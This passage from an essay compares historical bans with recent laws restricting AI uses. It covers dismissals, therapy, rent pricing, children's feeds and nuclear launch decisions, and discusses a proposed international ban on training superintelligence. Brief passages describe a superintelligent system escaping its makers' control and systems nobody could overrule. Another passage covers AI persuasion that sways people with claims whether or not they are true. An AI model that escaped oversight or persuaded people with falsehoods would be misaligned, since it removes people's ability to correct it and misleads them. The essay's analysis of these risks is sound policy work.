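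The core of the ban on selling children fits the view that these bans protect something real, because a child can't consent to being sold and a buyer may be unfit. But if protecting children were the main purpose, we would expect the law to check everyone who pays to become a parent. American agencies inspect the homes of couples who adopt, while California doesn't require this for couples who hire a surrogate. The evidence so far shows little sign that surrogacy harms the children. Susan Golombok and colleagues followed British families from the child's infancy and found in 2023 that children born through surrogacy were as well adjusted at age 20 as others. But the study included only 22 surrogacy families, and British surrogates receive much less money than American ones. Many of the remaining objections concern the surrogate and resemble the worries about poor people who sell a kidney.

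Disgust helps explain why the words "baby selling" can end a political argument. As with slavery and prison labour, people may react to the name more than to the practice, and the same money causes less outrage when it is called payment for "services". Italy is a partial exception, because its legislators also punished unpaid surrogacy, which no one could call buying a child.

The ban on selling children is easier to enforce against open sales than disguised ones. A couple can't easily raise a child without a birth certificate or a court order, so officials have a chance to notice an open purchase. This gives people a reason to falsify the papers, and a poor mother who can't read them may not discover what happened until years later. It is also unclear when a permitted fee becomes a price for the child, and the agencies that know most about each payment often receive it.

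## Rules that already forbid AI optimization

Governments have begun to restrict the use of AI in certain decisions. Like the ban on selling children, these rules leave most of the surrounding activity lawful. A Californian company can still dismiss workers and a New York landlord can still raise rent, but the law limits how far either may rely on a machine to work out whom to dismiss or what to charge. Five of these rules, as they stood in early December 2026, cover very different decisions.

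| Rule | Closed to AI | Still open to AI | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California on dismissals, from July 2027 | Deciding alone to dismiss or discipline an employee | Scoring and ranking employees, if a person corroborates the result | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |
| Illinois on therapy, from August 2025 | Talking to clients as a therapist, detecting their emotions, making therapeutic decisions alone | Scheduling, billing, notes, and treatment plans that a therapist approves | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation |
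| New York on rents, from December 2025 | Recommending rents from the data of two or more landlords | Analysing one landlord's own data | Attorney General and private plaintiffs |
| New York on children's feeds, from January 2027 | Using data about a child to choose what she sees, unless a parent consents | Search results and posts from accounts she follows | Attorney General |
| United States and China on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Deciding to use them | Everything else, including warning of attacks | Nobody |

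The rules on therapy, rents and feeds are at least partly bans on AI optimization, because they forbid a use no matter how well the system performs. The rules on dismissals and nuclear weapons mostly require only that a human take part. The European Union's AI Act has also banned some uses outright since February 2025, including social scoring and software that infers people's emotions at work or school.

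### Decisions a person must answer for

California's law would apply to the warehouse that wants to dismiss 20 of its 400 packers. The law, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids an employer to rely "solely" on an automated system when dismissing or disciplining someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision, using the data behind the system's score or other evidence, such as a supervisor's evaluations. If the reviewer can't corroborate the score or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must give the dismissed packer written notice that a system was the main basis for the decision, and she can ask for a description of the data about her.

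The warehouse could therefore keep using its list. A manager could check the scanner records of the 20 packers, see that each handled few parcels, and confirm the dismissals. The records will usually match the scores because the system calculated the scores from them. A conscientious manager might reject a score as "incomplete" because it leaves out a packer's skill at calming angry drivers, but the company chooses the manager. The law seems better at catching mistakes, such as confusing two packers with the same name, than at stopping a company from optimizing for the number of parcels handled.

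The penalty is $500 per violation. If each dismissal counts as one violation, ignoring the law for all 20 packers would cost the company $10,000, though prosecutors may also seek punitive damages. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) points out that the law doesn't define "primarily relies" and gives workers no separate right to sue. But once someone shows that an employer used a system to dismiss a worker, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or did not primarily rely on the system.

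A few clauses are outright bans. An employer may not use a system to infer a worker's race, religion or other protected status, or to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and then punish them. A company that could predict perfectly who was about to report a safety violation still couldn't act on the prediction, even with a manager's approval.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 30 September 2026, a year after vetoing a broader version. *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the earlier bill also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that Newsom objected to that bill's limits on customer ratings, which he thought could stop companies from rewarding good workers. The new law lists online customer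 reviews among the evidence that may corroborate a score.

ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) quotes the law's sponsor, the state senator Jerry McNerney, as saying that AI systems are prone to errors and bias and that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans". If software made fewer mistakes than managers do, the worry about errors would favour letting it decide alone, but the second reason would still require human control. The law contains no exemption for accurate systems, which makes more sense if a person ought to answer for a dismissal. A packer can argue with a manager, ask for his reasons, and complain to his superiors if he lied to her.

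A similar idea underlies the statement on nuclear weapons that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them, but signed no treaty, defined no terms and arranged no inspections. The following month, the US Congress stated in its annual defence act that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

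Neither text stops a government from using AI to detect an attack or draw up options for a response. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was a false alarm. A president with minutes to respond would find it much harder to disagree with such a warning if it came from a system that was nearly always right. He would control the decision in the same limited sense as the warehouse manager who checks a score against the records it came from. Still, the case for requiring a human is stronger here than in the warehouse, because a mistaken launch can't be undone and there are no past nuclear exchanges from which to measure how well a system would decide.

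### Optimizers that harm the people they target

Landlords who compete have a reason to keep rents down. Suppose a landlord has 100 flats let at $2,000 a month each, which brings in $200,000. If she raises the rent to $2,200 and her neighbours don't, 20 tenants might leave, and she would take in $176,000. If the neighbours raise their rents too, perhaps only five would leave, and she would take in $209,000. Software that collects data from all the landlords and advises each of them can lead them to raise rents together without ever speaking to one another.

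According to Multifamily Dive (2026), New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, made this kind of argument in court, saying that pricing algorithms can let landlords charge much more than they could in a competitive market. The state's law applies to software that performs a "coordinating function". The bill published by the New York State Senate (2025) defines this as collecting prices or other lease information from two or more landlords, analysing it by computer, and recommending rents or lease terms. Software that sets rents under the state's rent-control laws is exempt.

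Human review is no defence under this law. A landlord who considers the software's recommendation and then adopts it still breaks the law if she acts knowingly or recklessly. In California, by contrast, a manager can make a dismissal lawful by reviewing the score and agreeing with it.

RealPage, a company that sells such software, sued, and on 29 September 2026 a federal judge temporarily stopped the Attorney General from enforcing the clause on landlords. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) reports that the judge objected to the clause because it covers public data as well as private data. It would stop a landlord from following the advice of a consultant who had run public rents through a computer. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026) explains that the judge treated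 the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects, though she called the case a "close call". This reasoning could threaten other laws that restrict what software may recommend about prices.

A separate clause still forbids companies from helping landlords agree not to compete, including by licensing them such software. In October, James asked the judge to reconsider, and RealPage opposed the request (Monterose, 2026, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*). New Jersey passed a similar law in July 2026. It may be easier to defend in court because it is tied to information competitors don't publish.

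The narrower New Jersey approach also fits the reason for the ban better. If ten landlords met and agreed on the same rents, they would already be breaking the law against price-fixing. Software that pools their private figures gives them a way round that law. A landlord who uses software to study advertisements is just doing faster what landlords have always done.

New York's rule on children's feeds also aims to protect the people an optimizer works on. *Attorney General James and Governor Hochul Release Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, a July 2026 announcement from the New York Attorney General, describes personalized feeds as designed to keep people using a platform and links them to depression, anxiety, and eating and sleep disorders among minors. This link doesn't show how much of the harm the feeds cause, since unhappy teenagers may spend more time on their phones.

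According to Hunton's *New York Attorney General Releases Final Rules for SAFE for Kids Act* (2026), a feed is legally "addictive" if it recommends or prioritizes other users' posts based on information associated with the user or her device, or on what she has looked at before. The definition doesn't mention harm or time spent. The rules apply to platforms whose users spend at least 20 per cent of their time on such feeds, though most smaller platforms are exempt.

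This definition is easier to apply than one based on a company's aims, because an investigator can check which data a feed uses. But it doesn't match the goal exactly. A personalized feed designed to get a 13-year-old to bed on time would need a parent's consent. A platform could apparently show every child the same stream of videos without consent, even if it had picked the ones most children find hardest to stop watching.

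Companies must still let a child without parental consent use their platforms, with posts from accounts she follows shown in a set order, such as by date, according to Mondaq's *New York Becomes First State To Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026). Parents can lift the restriction, so the ban is weaker than the one on selling a vote, which nobody can waive on the voter's behalf. The penalty is up to $5,000 per violation, but the Attorney General can take companies to court only after 24 July 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes Rules For The SAFE For Kids Act*.

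The rules may not start on time. *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026), a report on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, says that NetChoice, a trade group of internet companies, has asked a federal judge to block them before January. California passed a similar law in 2024, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand.

### Goods that may be impossible to score

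A legislature might also forbid AI optimization because no score can capture what matters in a decision. None of the five rules gives this as its main reason, though Illinois's therapy law, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, comes close. Under the Act, a licensed therapist may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, detect their emotions or mental states, or make independent therapeutic decisions. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. It may also keep notes, but the client must first agree in writing if it works from a recorded session. Nobody may offer the public therapy by AI alone. The regulator can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing.

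The act's stated purpose is to ensure that qualified professionals provide therapy. If that were the only concern, the state could have licensed AI systems that passed a suitable test, as it licenses people. Instead it barred AI from therapeutic communication entirely. The act's definition of that term includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy", so lawmakers may have thought that a client needs another person's attention, which a symptom questionnaire wouldn't measure. They may also have wanted to protect therapists from competition, since MeriTalk SLG reports that preserving jobs in mental health care was one of the law's aims.

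The law took effect in August 2025. *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape of AI therapy apps* (Associated Press, 2025) reported that some apps had blocked users in states with such laws. Earkick stopped calling its chatbot an "empathetic AI counselor" and began calling it a "chatbot for self care". Illinois exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, so a new name may be enough to keep some products legal.

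The ban may also deprive some patients of useful treatment. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested a therapy chatbot for four weeks on adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. Their symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list. That is an easy comparison to beat, and the trial didn't compare the chatbot with a human therapist, but many people who can't afford a therapist get no treatment at all. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly begins with the finding that research on AI in mental health care could bring treatment to underserved groups.

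In *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley tested how many Americans would object to AI doing a job even if it did the job better than people. They surveyed 2,357 people chosen to match the census on age, sex and other characteristics. Each participant gave ten ratings, for a total of 23,570 across 940 occupations. Participants said whether AI should take over an occupation with the abilities it had at the time, and then whether it should if it outperformed humans at a lower cost.

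| Result | Share of the 940 occupations |
|---|---|
| People supported automation with AI as it was | 30% |
| People supported automation if AI was better and cheaper | 58% |
| People found automation morally repugnant however well AI performed | 12% |

The occupations in the last row include caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership. Friis and Riley call objections to automating them principle-based, and these objections resemble the repugnance that Roth describes towards certain sales. Most other resistance was performance-based: it faded when people imagined a better machine. For the remaining 30 per cent or so of occupations, people did not support automation even with better and cheaper AI, but apparently did not find it repugnant either.

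These attitudes seem to depend more on results than attitudes to kidney sales do, since most people in the survey by Elias and colleagues gave the same answer no matter how many transplants payment would bring. The comparison is rough because one survey counted people and the other counted occupations. People imagining an excellent AI therapist may also misjudge how they would feel about a real one.

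The survey clearly supports only one of the five rules, the ban on AI therapy. Friis and Riley asked about replacing whole occupations, while the rules on dismissals, rents and feeds each restrict one kind of decision. A person could welcome an automated warehouse and still want a human to decide who loses a job. They also found that the occupations people wanted to protect tend to pay more and employ a larger share of white and female workers. Laws based on these attitudes could leave poorer workers more exposed to automation.

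### Forbidding a capability

All five rules restrict what people may do with AI systems, whatever else those systems can do. A proposed ban on *superintelligence*, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would instead stop people from building such a system. One detailed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce the ban worldwide.

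The draft relies mainly on limits on *training*, the process in which computers adjust an AI system's internal numbers until it performs well. It measures the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations:

1. Up to 10²² operations, anyone may train a system without permission.
2. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the coalition must approve and monitor the run.
3. Above 10²⁴, training is forbidden.

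Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese system released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the upper limit would allow. People could keep using existing systems, but nobody could train another on that scale. To prevent secret training, the coalition would track the specialized chips that training requires. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The coalition would also forbid some research, because better methods could produce a more capable system from the same number of operations.

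A ban on a capability and a ban on a use can each allow what the other forbids. The warehouse could keep dismissing packers by predicted output under the draft agreement, because the software it already has would remain legal. California's law on dismissals wouldn't stop a laboratory from building a superintelligence, as long as the laboratory didn't let the system fire anyone.

Scher and colleagues restrict the capability because they think nobody knows how to make a superintelligence act in human interests. A law against a use depends on someone controlling the system and being able to decide not to use it that way. An employer who breaks California's law can pay a fine and change his methods. If a system had escaped its makers' control, a fine would come too late, and the makers might be unable to change its behavior.

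The closest parallel among the older bans is the power of courts to condemn a slave ship for its equipment alone. Naval officers could recognize such equipment, but dangerous training is harder to recognize. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. The number of operations is only a proxy, and it becomes less reliable as methods improve. Their proposed limit is low for this reason, so the ban would also stop many harmless systems.

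They acknowledge other drawbacks. The agreement would give up useful inventions, end the American lead in AI and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also say bans are usually not the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, and that governments don't yet have the political will for this one. They see the ban lasting until people can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Illinois's ban on AI therapy, by contrast, has no provision for lifting it if the systems become safe.

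## Whether the reasons carry over to AI

In early December 2026, none of the five AI rules had been in effect for much more than two years, and two had not taken effect at all. That is too short a record to tell whether they will become lasting bans. But the three explanations of why the older bans lasted lead to different forecasts for the new ones.

### Three forecasts

If bans last because they protect something real, a rule's prospects depend on whether the harm grows or shrinks as the software improves. Better software will make fewer mistakes about which packers are slow, so California's law will have to rest more on its sponsor's other reason, that people should stay in control. But better software would also make it easier for landlords to raise rents together, and a feed that gets better at keeping a 13-year-old awake does more harm. We would therefore expect the case for New York's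 two rules, on rents and feeds, to get stronger with time.

If bans last through disgust, different rules look secure. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a post on Alvin Roth's blog, reports how repugnant Americans in Friis and Riley's survey found automating particular jobs, on a scale from 1 to 7. Clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, marriage and family therapists 5.64 and administrative law judges 5.62, while file clerks scored 2.17. Illinois's ban on AI therapy looks safe on these figures. Disgust will do little to protect New York's rule on rents, since tenants can object to a rent without minding that a computer suggested it.

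A high score doesn't always reflect disgust, though. Athletes scored 5.52, but a robot sprinter would disgust almost no one. People probably objected because a race is supposed to show what a human can do. A machine's win wouldn't show that, just as the hired friend doesn't provide the friendship the buyer wanted.

Some of the opposition to AI seems firm. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* covered four uses of AI. Most participants did not oppose them, but most of those who did said they would still object if AI proved beneficial. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, measures a similar objection to autonomous weapons. It uses statements such as that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, and leaves aside whether the weapons would spare civilians. But it is easy to say "never" about a machine one hasn't lived with. Americans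 who found life insurance indecent in the early nineteenth century might have said the same about it. People also tend to keep what they are used to, so habit will help a ban only if the ban comes before they get used to the software.

If bans last where they are hard to break, the forecast depends on the checklist drawn from Nadelmann's work. One question on that checklist was added from the case of vote buying, and it asks whether someone who breaks the ban can tell that he got what he wanted. In the table, the votes column assumes a secret ballot, and the slave trade column describes the 1840s.

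| Question | Vote selling | Slave trade | Kidney sales | AI dismissals in California | Shared rent software in New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible? | No: a private deal | Yes: ocean-going ships | Partly: hospitals record the surgery but not the payment | No: a calculation inside the company | Partly: suppliers advertise their software |
| Scarce equipment or skill? | No | Yes: ships and crews | Yes: surgeons and laboratories | No: scanner records and a laptop | Partly: someone must pool rivals' figures |
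| Someone to report it? | Seldom: both sides gain | Seldom: captives could not reach a court | Seldom: both sides want the deal | Yes, if the worker finds out | Partly: tenants see the rent but not its source |
| Demand met another way? | Yes: lawful campaigning | Partly: indentured workers | Partly: dialysis, gifts and exchanges | Yes: managers can choose | Yes: a landlord's own data |
| Powerful actors gain by defecting? | Yes: politicians | Yes: states that sheltered slave ships | Some: hospitals abroad | Yes: large employers | Yes: large landlords |
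| Clear line? | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | No: "primarily relies" has no definition | Fairly: data from two or more landlords |
| Can the offender check the result? | Seldom | Yes | Yes | Yes: the parcel count | Yes: the rent comes in |

Nobody knows how to weigh these answers, but California's rule on dismissals looks like the easiest of the five to break. An employer can break it on a laptop, and outsiders can't see the calculation. The answers for California's rule resemble those for vote buying before the secret ballot, when the law against it had little effect. Shared rent software should be easier to control, if New York's law survives in court. Landlords need a supplier to pool their figures, and an investigator can watch a few suppliers more easily than thousands of landlords. A government can supervise transplant surgeons in much the same way.

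The secret ballot worked by denying vote buyers information they needed. New York's rules similarly keep rivals' figures out of rent software and a child's data out of her feed. California lets the employer keep his scanner records and, at most, requires a person to check the result. A rule closer to the secret ballot would stop the warehouse from storing each packer's parcel count for more than, say, a week. The company could still notice that a belt had jammed, but it would have little data for ranking 400 people.

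### A payment and a matter of degree

A sale usually involves a payment on a particular day, which leaves evidence for a court to judge. Optimization has no comparable event. Suppose the warehouse manager sorts a spreadsheet by parcels handled and reviews the bottom 20 workers. The next year he subtracts ten parcels for each error. Then he buys a program that calculates the penalty from past records, and later one that predicts next year's output. Each step is small, and all four lists may contain mostly the same people. A law that forbids only the last list will seem arbitrary, but one that forbids the first would stop managers from using even simple arithmetic to compare workers.

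This makes an AI ban harder to write, but the older bans had the same problem. Control over another person comes in degrees, so the Slavery Convention had to cover "any or all" of an owner's powers. It can be hard to tell a surrogate's expenses from a price for the child. Courts and legislatures relied on facts they could check, such as whether the surrogate got her fee only after handing over the baby. New York did the same when it defined its rent ban by the use of data from two or more landlords. Such tests catch some harmless acts and miss some harmful ones, and companies soon learn what they allow. We should therefore expect more evasion of bans on optimization than of bans on sale, but lawmakers can still define what is banned.

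### A bounded loss and a lost race

A country that bans kidney sales gives up some transplants, but Iran's legal market doesn't add to that loss. A company that refuses to use AI, however, may lose customers to one that uses it. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, argues that every developer of advanced AI faces this problem. A developer that goes ahead can win the market if its rivals hold back, and it avoids falling behind if they don't. As in the vote-selling trap, each company or government therefore goes ahead, even if all of them would prefer a slower and safer pace.

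A law that binds all the competitors removes much of the competitive pressure. Every Californian warehouse will have to follow the same rule on dismissals, and a New York landlord can't move a block of flats to another state. Countries have also accepted losses to rivals. Britain gave up its slave trade while others kept theirs, and its colonies lost most of their share of the world's sugar market. But a government that feared losing a war, rather than a market, would find it much harder to hold back alone.

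Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI system Claude, once had a policy implying that it would pause if it could not keep catastrophic risks acceptably low, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable system if no competitor is close, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

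Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked because it contained an exception for reckless rivals, which the company later widened. Williams and Freund conclude that honesty about such limits is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also report Anthropic's argument that the promise gave it a reason not to admit that a system was dangerous enough to require a pause. Still, when Anthropic withdrew the promise, the situation it feared had, in the policy's words, "not yet arisen".

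Anthropic has since accepted a smaller loss. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced systems and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Investors don't seem to have minded, as the company's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). So a company may accept a delay of known length alone, but this one was unwilling to promise an open-ended pause that its rivals might not join.

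### People who can still do the work

After governments banned the sale of votes and kidneys, people still voted and donated kidneys, so nobody had to relearn anything. A ban on AI optimization works only if someone can still do the job without it. If software has ranked a company's packers for fifteen years, the manager who must independently confirm its ranking may never have judged a packer without it. He will probably agree with the software because he has no judgment of his own to compare with it.

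Barnett (2026) warns of the same problem on a larger scale in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. As companies, armies and households come to depend on AI, restraining it does more immediate harm, and the harm is more obvious. Barnett thinks this dependence would be hard to reverse. Plasma is the closest older case. Countries that import their immunoglobulin can't easily stop, because they don't have enough donors of their own.

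An early ban can preserve the skill. Illinois still needs human therapists, so people there have a reason to train as therapists. Elsewhere, employers can make people practise. The autopilot does most of the work on airliners, but pilots practise flying by hand because they must take over when it fails. California could make managers assess some packers before seeing any score. That would take time every year, and companies would be tempted to skip it. Losing the skill seems a more serious problem than lacking a clear line, because a legislature can amend a vague definition in a few months but can't quickly restore a skill nobody has practised.

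### The objection from kidney matching

A deeper problem with the analogy is that countries that forbid people to buy kidneys let software propose who should get them. Exchange programmes choose the swaps with the highest total score, and the American waiting list for kidneys from deceased donors also ranks patients by points. Countries that forbid vote buying let parties estimate how likely each voter is to support them, send canvassers where a visit seems most useful, and test many versions of a message. If a price and a score were wrong for the same reason, people who reject kidney sales should be uneasy about kidney matching, but few are. Matching software even made the ban on sales easier to accept, because it found transplants that needed no payment.

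People do object to a score that treats patients unfairly. For years, many American hospitals estimated kidney function with a formula that made Black patients appear healthier than other patients with the same blood test result, so some of them joined the transplant waiting list late. In 2022 and 2023, the national transplant network banned the formula and gave those patients credit for the time they had lost, but it continued to score patients.

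A reason against putting a price on something is therefore not automatically a reason against optimizing it. We have to check whether each reason still holds when no money is involved, and some don't. Kidney sales would favour the rich, but rules for matching kidneys to patients can ignore wealth. A matching score also doesn't treat a kidney as interchangeable with money. Walzer holds that medical care should go to the sick, and a score based on medical need can follow that principle more consistently than a tired coordinator would.

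The inequality argument applies to AI in a changed form. Two of Satz's features, weak agency and vulnerability, can apply to tenants and children as they do to a desperate seller, although nobody has offered them money. Tenants gain nothing when software raises their landlord's income, and a child may not realise that a platform picks videos to hold her attention. This supports New York's two rules, as well as California's ban on predicting which workers will exercise their legal rights and then punishing them. It gives no reason to forbid optimization that serves the people it affects, such as software that finds transplants for patients who joined an exchange to get one.

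Radin's domino theory carries over to AI as a prediction that needs evidence. If parcel counts decide who keeps a job, a packer who used to calm angry drivers may stop, much as a volunteer might stop giving blood when the service starts to pay. Her colleagues and the drivers would lose that help, which the scanners never recorded. But in field experiments, rewards usually increased blood donations, so we shouldn't assume that scores drive out unmeasured work. Warehouses could test this with similar experiments.

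Bans that forbid even giving something away carry over best to AI. A citizen may not hand over her vote even for free, whereas the objection to selling a kidney depends on the money. Someone who lets software decide whom to dismiss, or whether to launch a missile, is also giving a decision away. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) offers a reason this can seem wrong even if the software decides well. People usually think longer about a decision when others can judge them morally for it, and passing it to a machine that feels nothing looks like cheating and lets them avoid guilt. Tetlock's participants likewise thought better of a hospital manager who agonized over which of two dying children to save.

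Kidney matching also shows the limits of this reason. Nobody agonizes over each patient the software can't match. But people decided beforehand how many extra points a child should get, patients can ask them to defend that decision, and a surgeon may refuse a proposed match. The reason requires that someone decide and answer for the result at some stage, which leaves room for much optimization. It requires more when a mistake can't be undone, so the case for a human decision at the last moment is strongest for nuclear weapons.

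Mill objected to selling oneself into slavery because the sale ends all one's later choices. His objection also supports a limit on building systems that nobody could overrule, since a society that handed control to such a system would be in a similar position. A court can refuse to enforce a slavery contract, but it would have no such power over a system that could stay in control without the court's help.

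### Influence without payment

AI may make optimized campaigning much more powerful. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A typical chat lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

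In the first two experiments, the AI systems raised agreement by about 14 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by about 8, although they had chosen the topics, researched them for hours and could win £1,000. After about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still raised it by only about 10. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers by 7 pence.

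Most of the advantage seems to come from speed. The AI replied almost at once, with 294 words on average, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed people's views more, whether or not the claims were true, and people could hardly tell which claims were false.

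The ban on vote buying protects voters from a trap in which each sells for $2 and then loses $50. Honest persuasion doesn't create this trap, because the developer would have to show 501 people that his contract was good for them. But that requirement protects the town only if it is hard to convince 501 people of something false. If a chatbot could do that easily, it would leave voters slightly worse off than bribery would, since they would lose the $50 without getting the $2. The secret ballot lets a bribed voter take the money and vote as she likes, but it wouldn't help here, because a persuaded voter already wants to vote as the developer hoped.

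The experiments don't show that AI can do this in an election. They measured opinions and small gifts rather than votes, and the researchers paid people to take part, whereas a real voter can close the window. When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. But a campaign can limit this fading by saving its conversations for the last week before an election. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

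Whether such influence would defeat the ban's purpose depends on which purpose we mean. A persuaded voter still chooses what she thinks best, which a bribed voter may not. But if only rich campaigns can afford the best systems, money could again decide elections. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion might also help small campaigns against rich ones, so it could either increase or reduce inequality. They add that even if every campaign had the same system, the company that built it could decide which positions it would argue for.

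These risks don't justify a general ban on optimized campaigning. In 1883 Parliament limited candidates' spending but let them keep campaigning. Lawmakers could similarly limit how much and how fast a campaign's chatbot writes. The experiments suggest this would remove the chatbot's advantage over a skilled person in any one conversation, but the campaign could still hold a million such conversations at once. An American court might also treat the limit as a restriction on speech.

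### Whether past bans are a guide

People who want to restrict AI often find past bans encouraging. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and nearly all of them have since renounced chemical weapons. Sceptics reply that those chemicals and weapons mattered far less to the economy than AI will. If AI could do most human work, they argue, it might produce most future growth, so pausing it would be like pausing electricity in 1880.

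The size of the loss matters. The campaign against the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year. If doing without more advanced AI lowered a country's growth by three percentage points a year, its income after ten years would be about a quarter lower than otherwise. The three points are an assumption, but simple models of an economy in which AI can replace human labour imply a far bigger change. The ozone case was also easier because a few large companies made the chemicals, earned only a small part of their revenue from them, and could sell replacements.

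Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight points, such as how easily inspectors can verify a ban and how much warning governments get. He finds AI the hardest to control on every one. Three problems make this result less decisive. Two of the eight points rest on the same fact, that AI has commercial as well as military value. He treats biological weapons as observable, yet the Soviet Union hid a huge programme for years after joining the treaty against them. He also compares AI only with weapons, which leaves out the slave trade, a very profitable business that governments eventually suppressed.

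Barnett's evidence also makes inspecting AI look more feasible than Dasdan suggests. Dasdan argues that developers can hide their work because it is software. But according to Barnett, training a leading system may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, and a small number of factories make nearly all of them. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other, yet both accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties. Barnett acknowledges that world leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections for AI today.

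Past bans are a fair guide to laws like California's, which restrict one use of AI and cost the economy little. They are a poorer guide to a ban on building more capable systems, which could cost more than any of the older bans did. People could still use existing AI under that ban, and it is already a good substitute for many purposes. The ban's supporters would accept the cost because they think the alternative may be human extinction. If that danger is real, which the history of bans can't settle, electricity is a bad comparison, because nobody in 1880 had good reason to think it might kill everyone.

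Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the danger depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. He has an interest in this conclusion, since a ban would hurt his company. But he also proposes laws that would let regulators block the training or release of a system they judged too dangerous. That would be closer to licensing than to the ban on selling votes, because a company could proceed once it had shown that its system was safe enough.

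### How late a ban can come

The older bans could come late and still work. Europeans had traded in African slaves for more than three centuries before Britain turned against the trade, and Parliament first outlawed bribing voters about 150 years before it found measures that worked. Barnett thinks governments may not get a second chance with AI. He lists fifteen developments that would make restraint harder. He considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the release of a catastrophically dangerous system.

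His argument depends heavily on the difference between training a system and running it. A system that takes tens of thousands of chips to train may run on only a few. The numbers that make up a leading system take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. Once such a system existed, inspectors would have to look for small groups of chips as well as huge data centres.

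Better methods also weaken any limit on the computation used in training. Barnett cites estimates that they reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as Scher and colleagues would allow. Developers could train an equally capable system within that limit after about 15 months at the slower rate, or about four months at the faster one. The limit would have to keep falling unless governments also restricted research.

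Barnett admits that nobody can say in advance when it will be too late, and he recommends acting early. The ban on kidney sales offers some support for this, because Congress passed it before any established American business depended on the trade, whereas Parliament had to pay slave owners £20 million when it abolished slavery. But an early ban rests on guesses about harm, and Freitas-Groff's study of referendums suggests that a law can stay in force for decades whether or not those guesses were right.

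Barnett's own proposals reduce this risk because they stop short of a ban. He wants governments to track AI chips, keep chip production in a few places, develop ways to monitor how the chips are used, and require companies to report what their systems can do. Developers could continue their work in the meantime. One drawback is that smaller companies might have to rent chips in large data centres instead of buying their own. But a government could abandon the measures much more easily than it could recover a dangerous system after its release.
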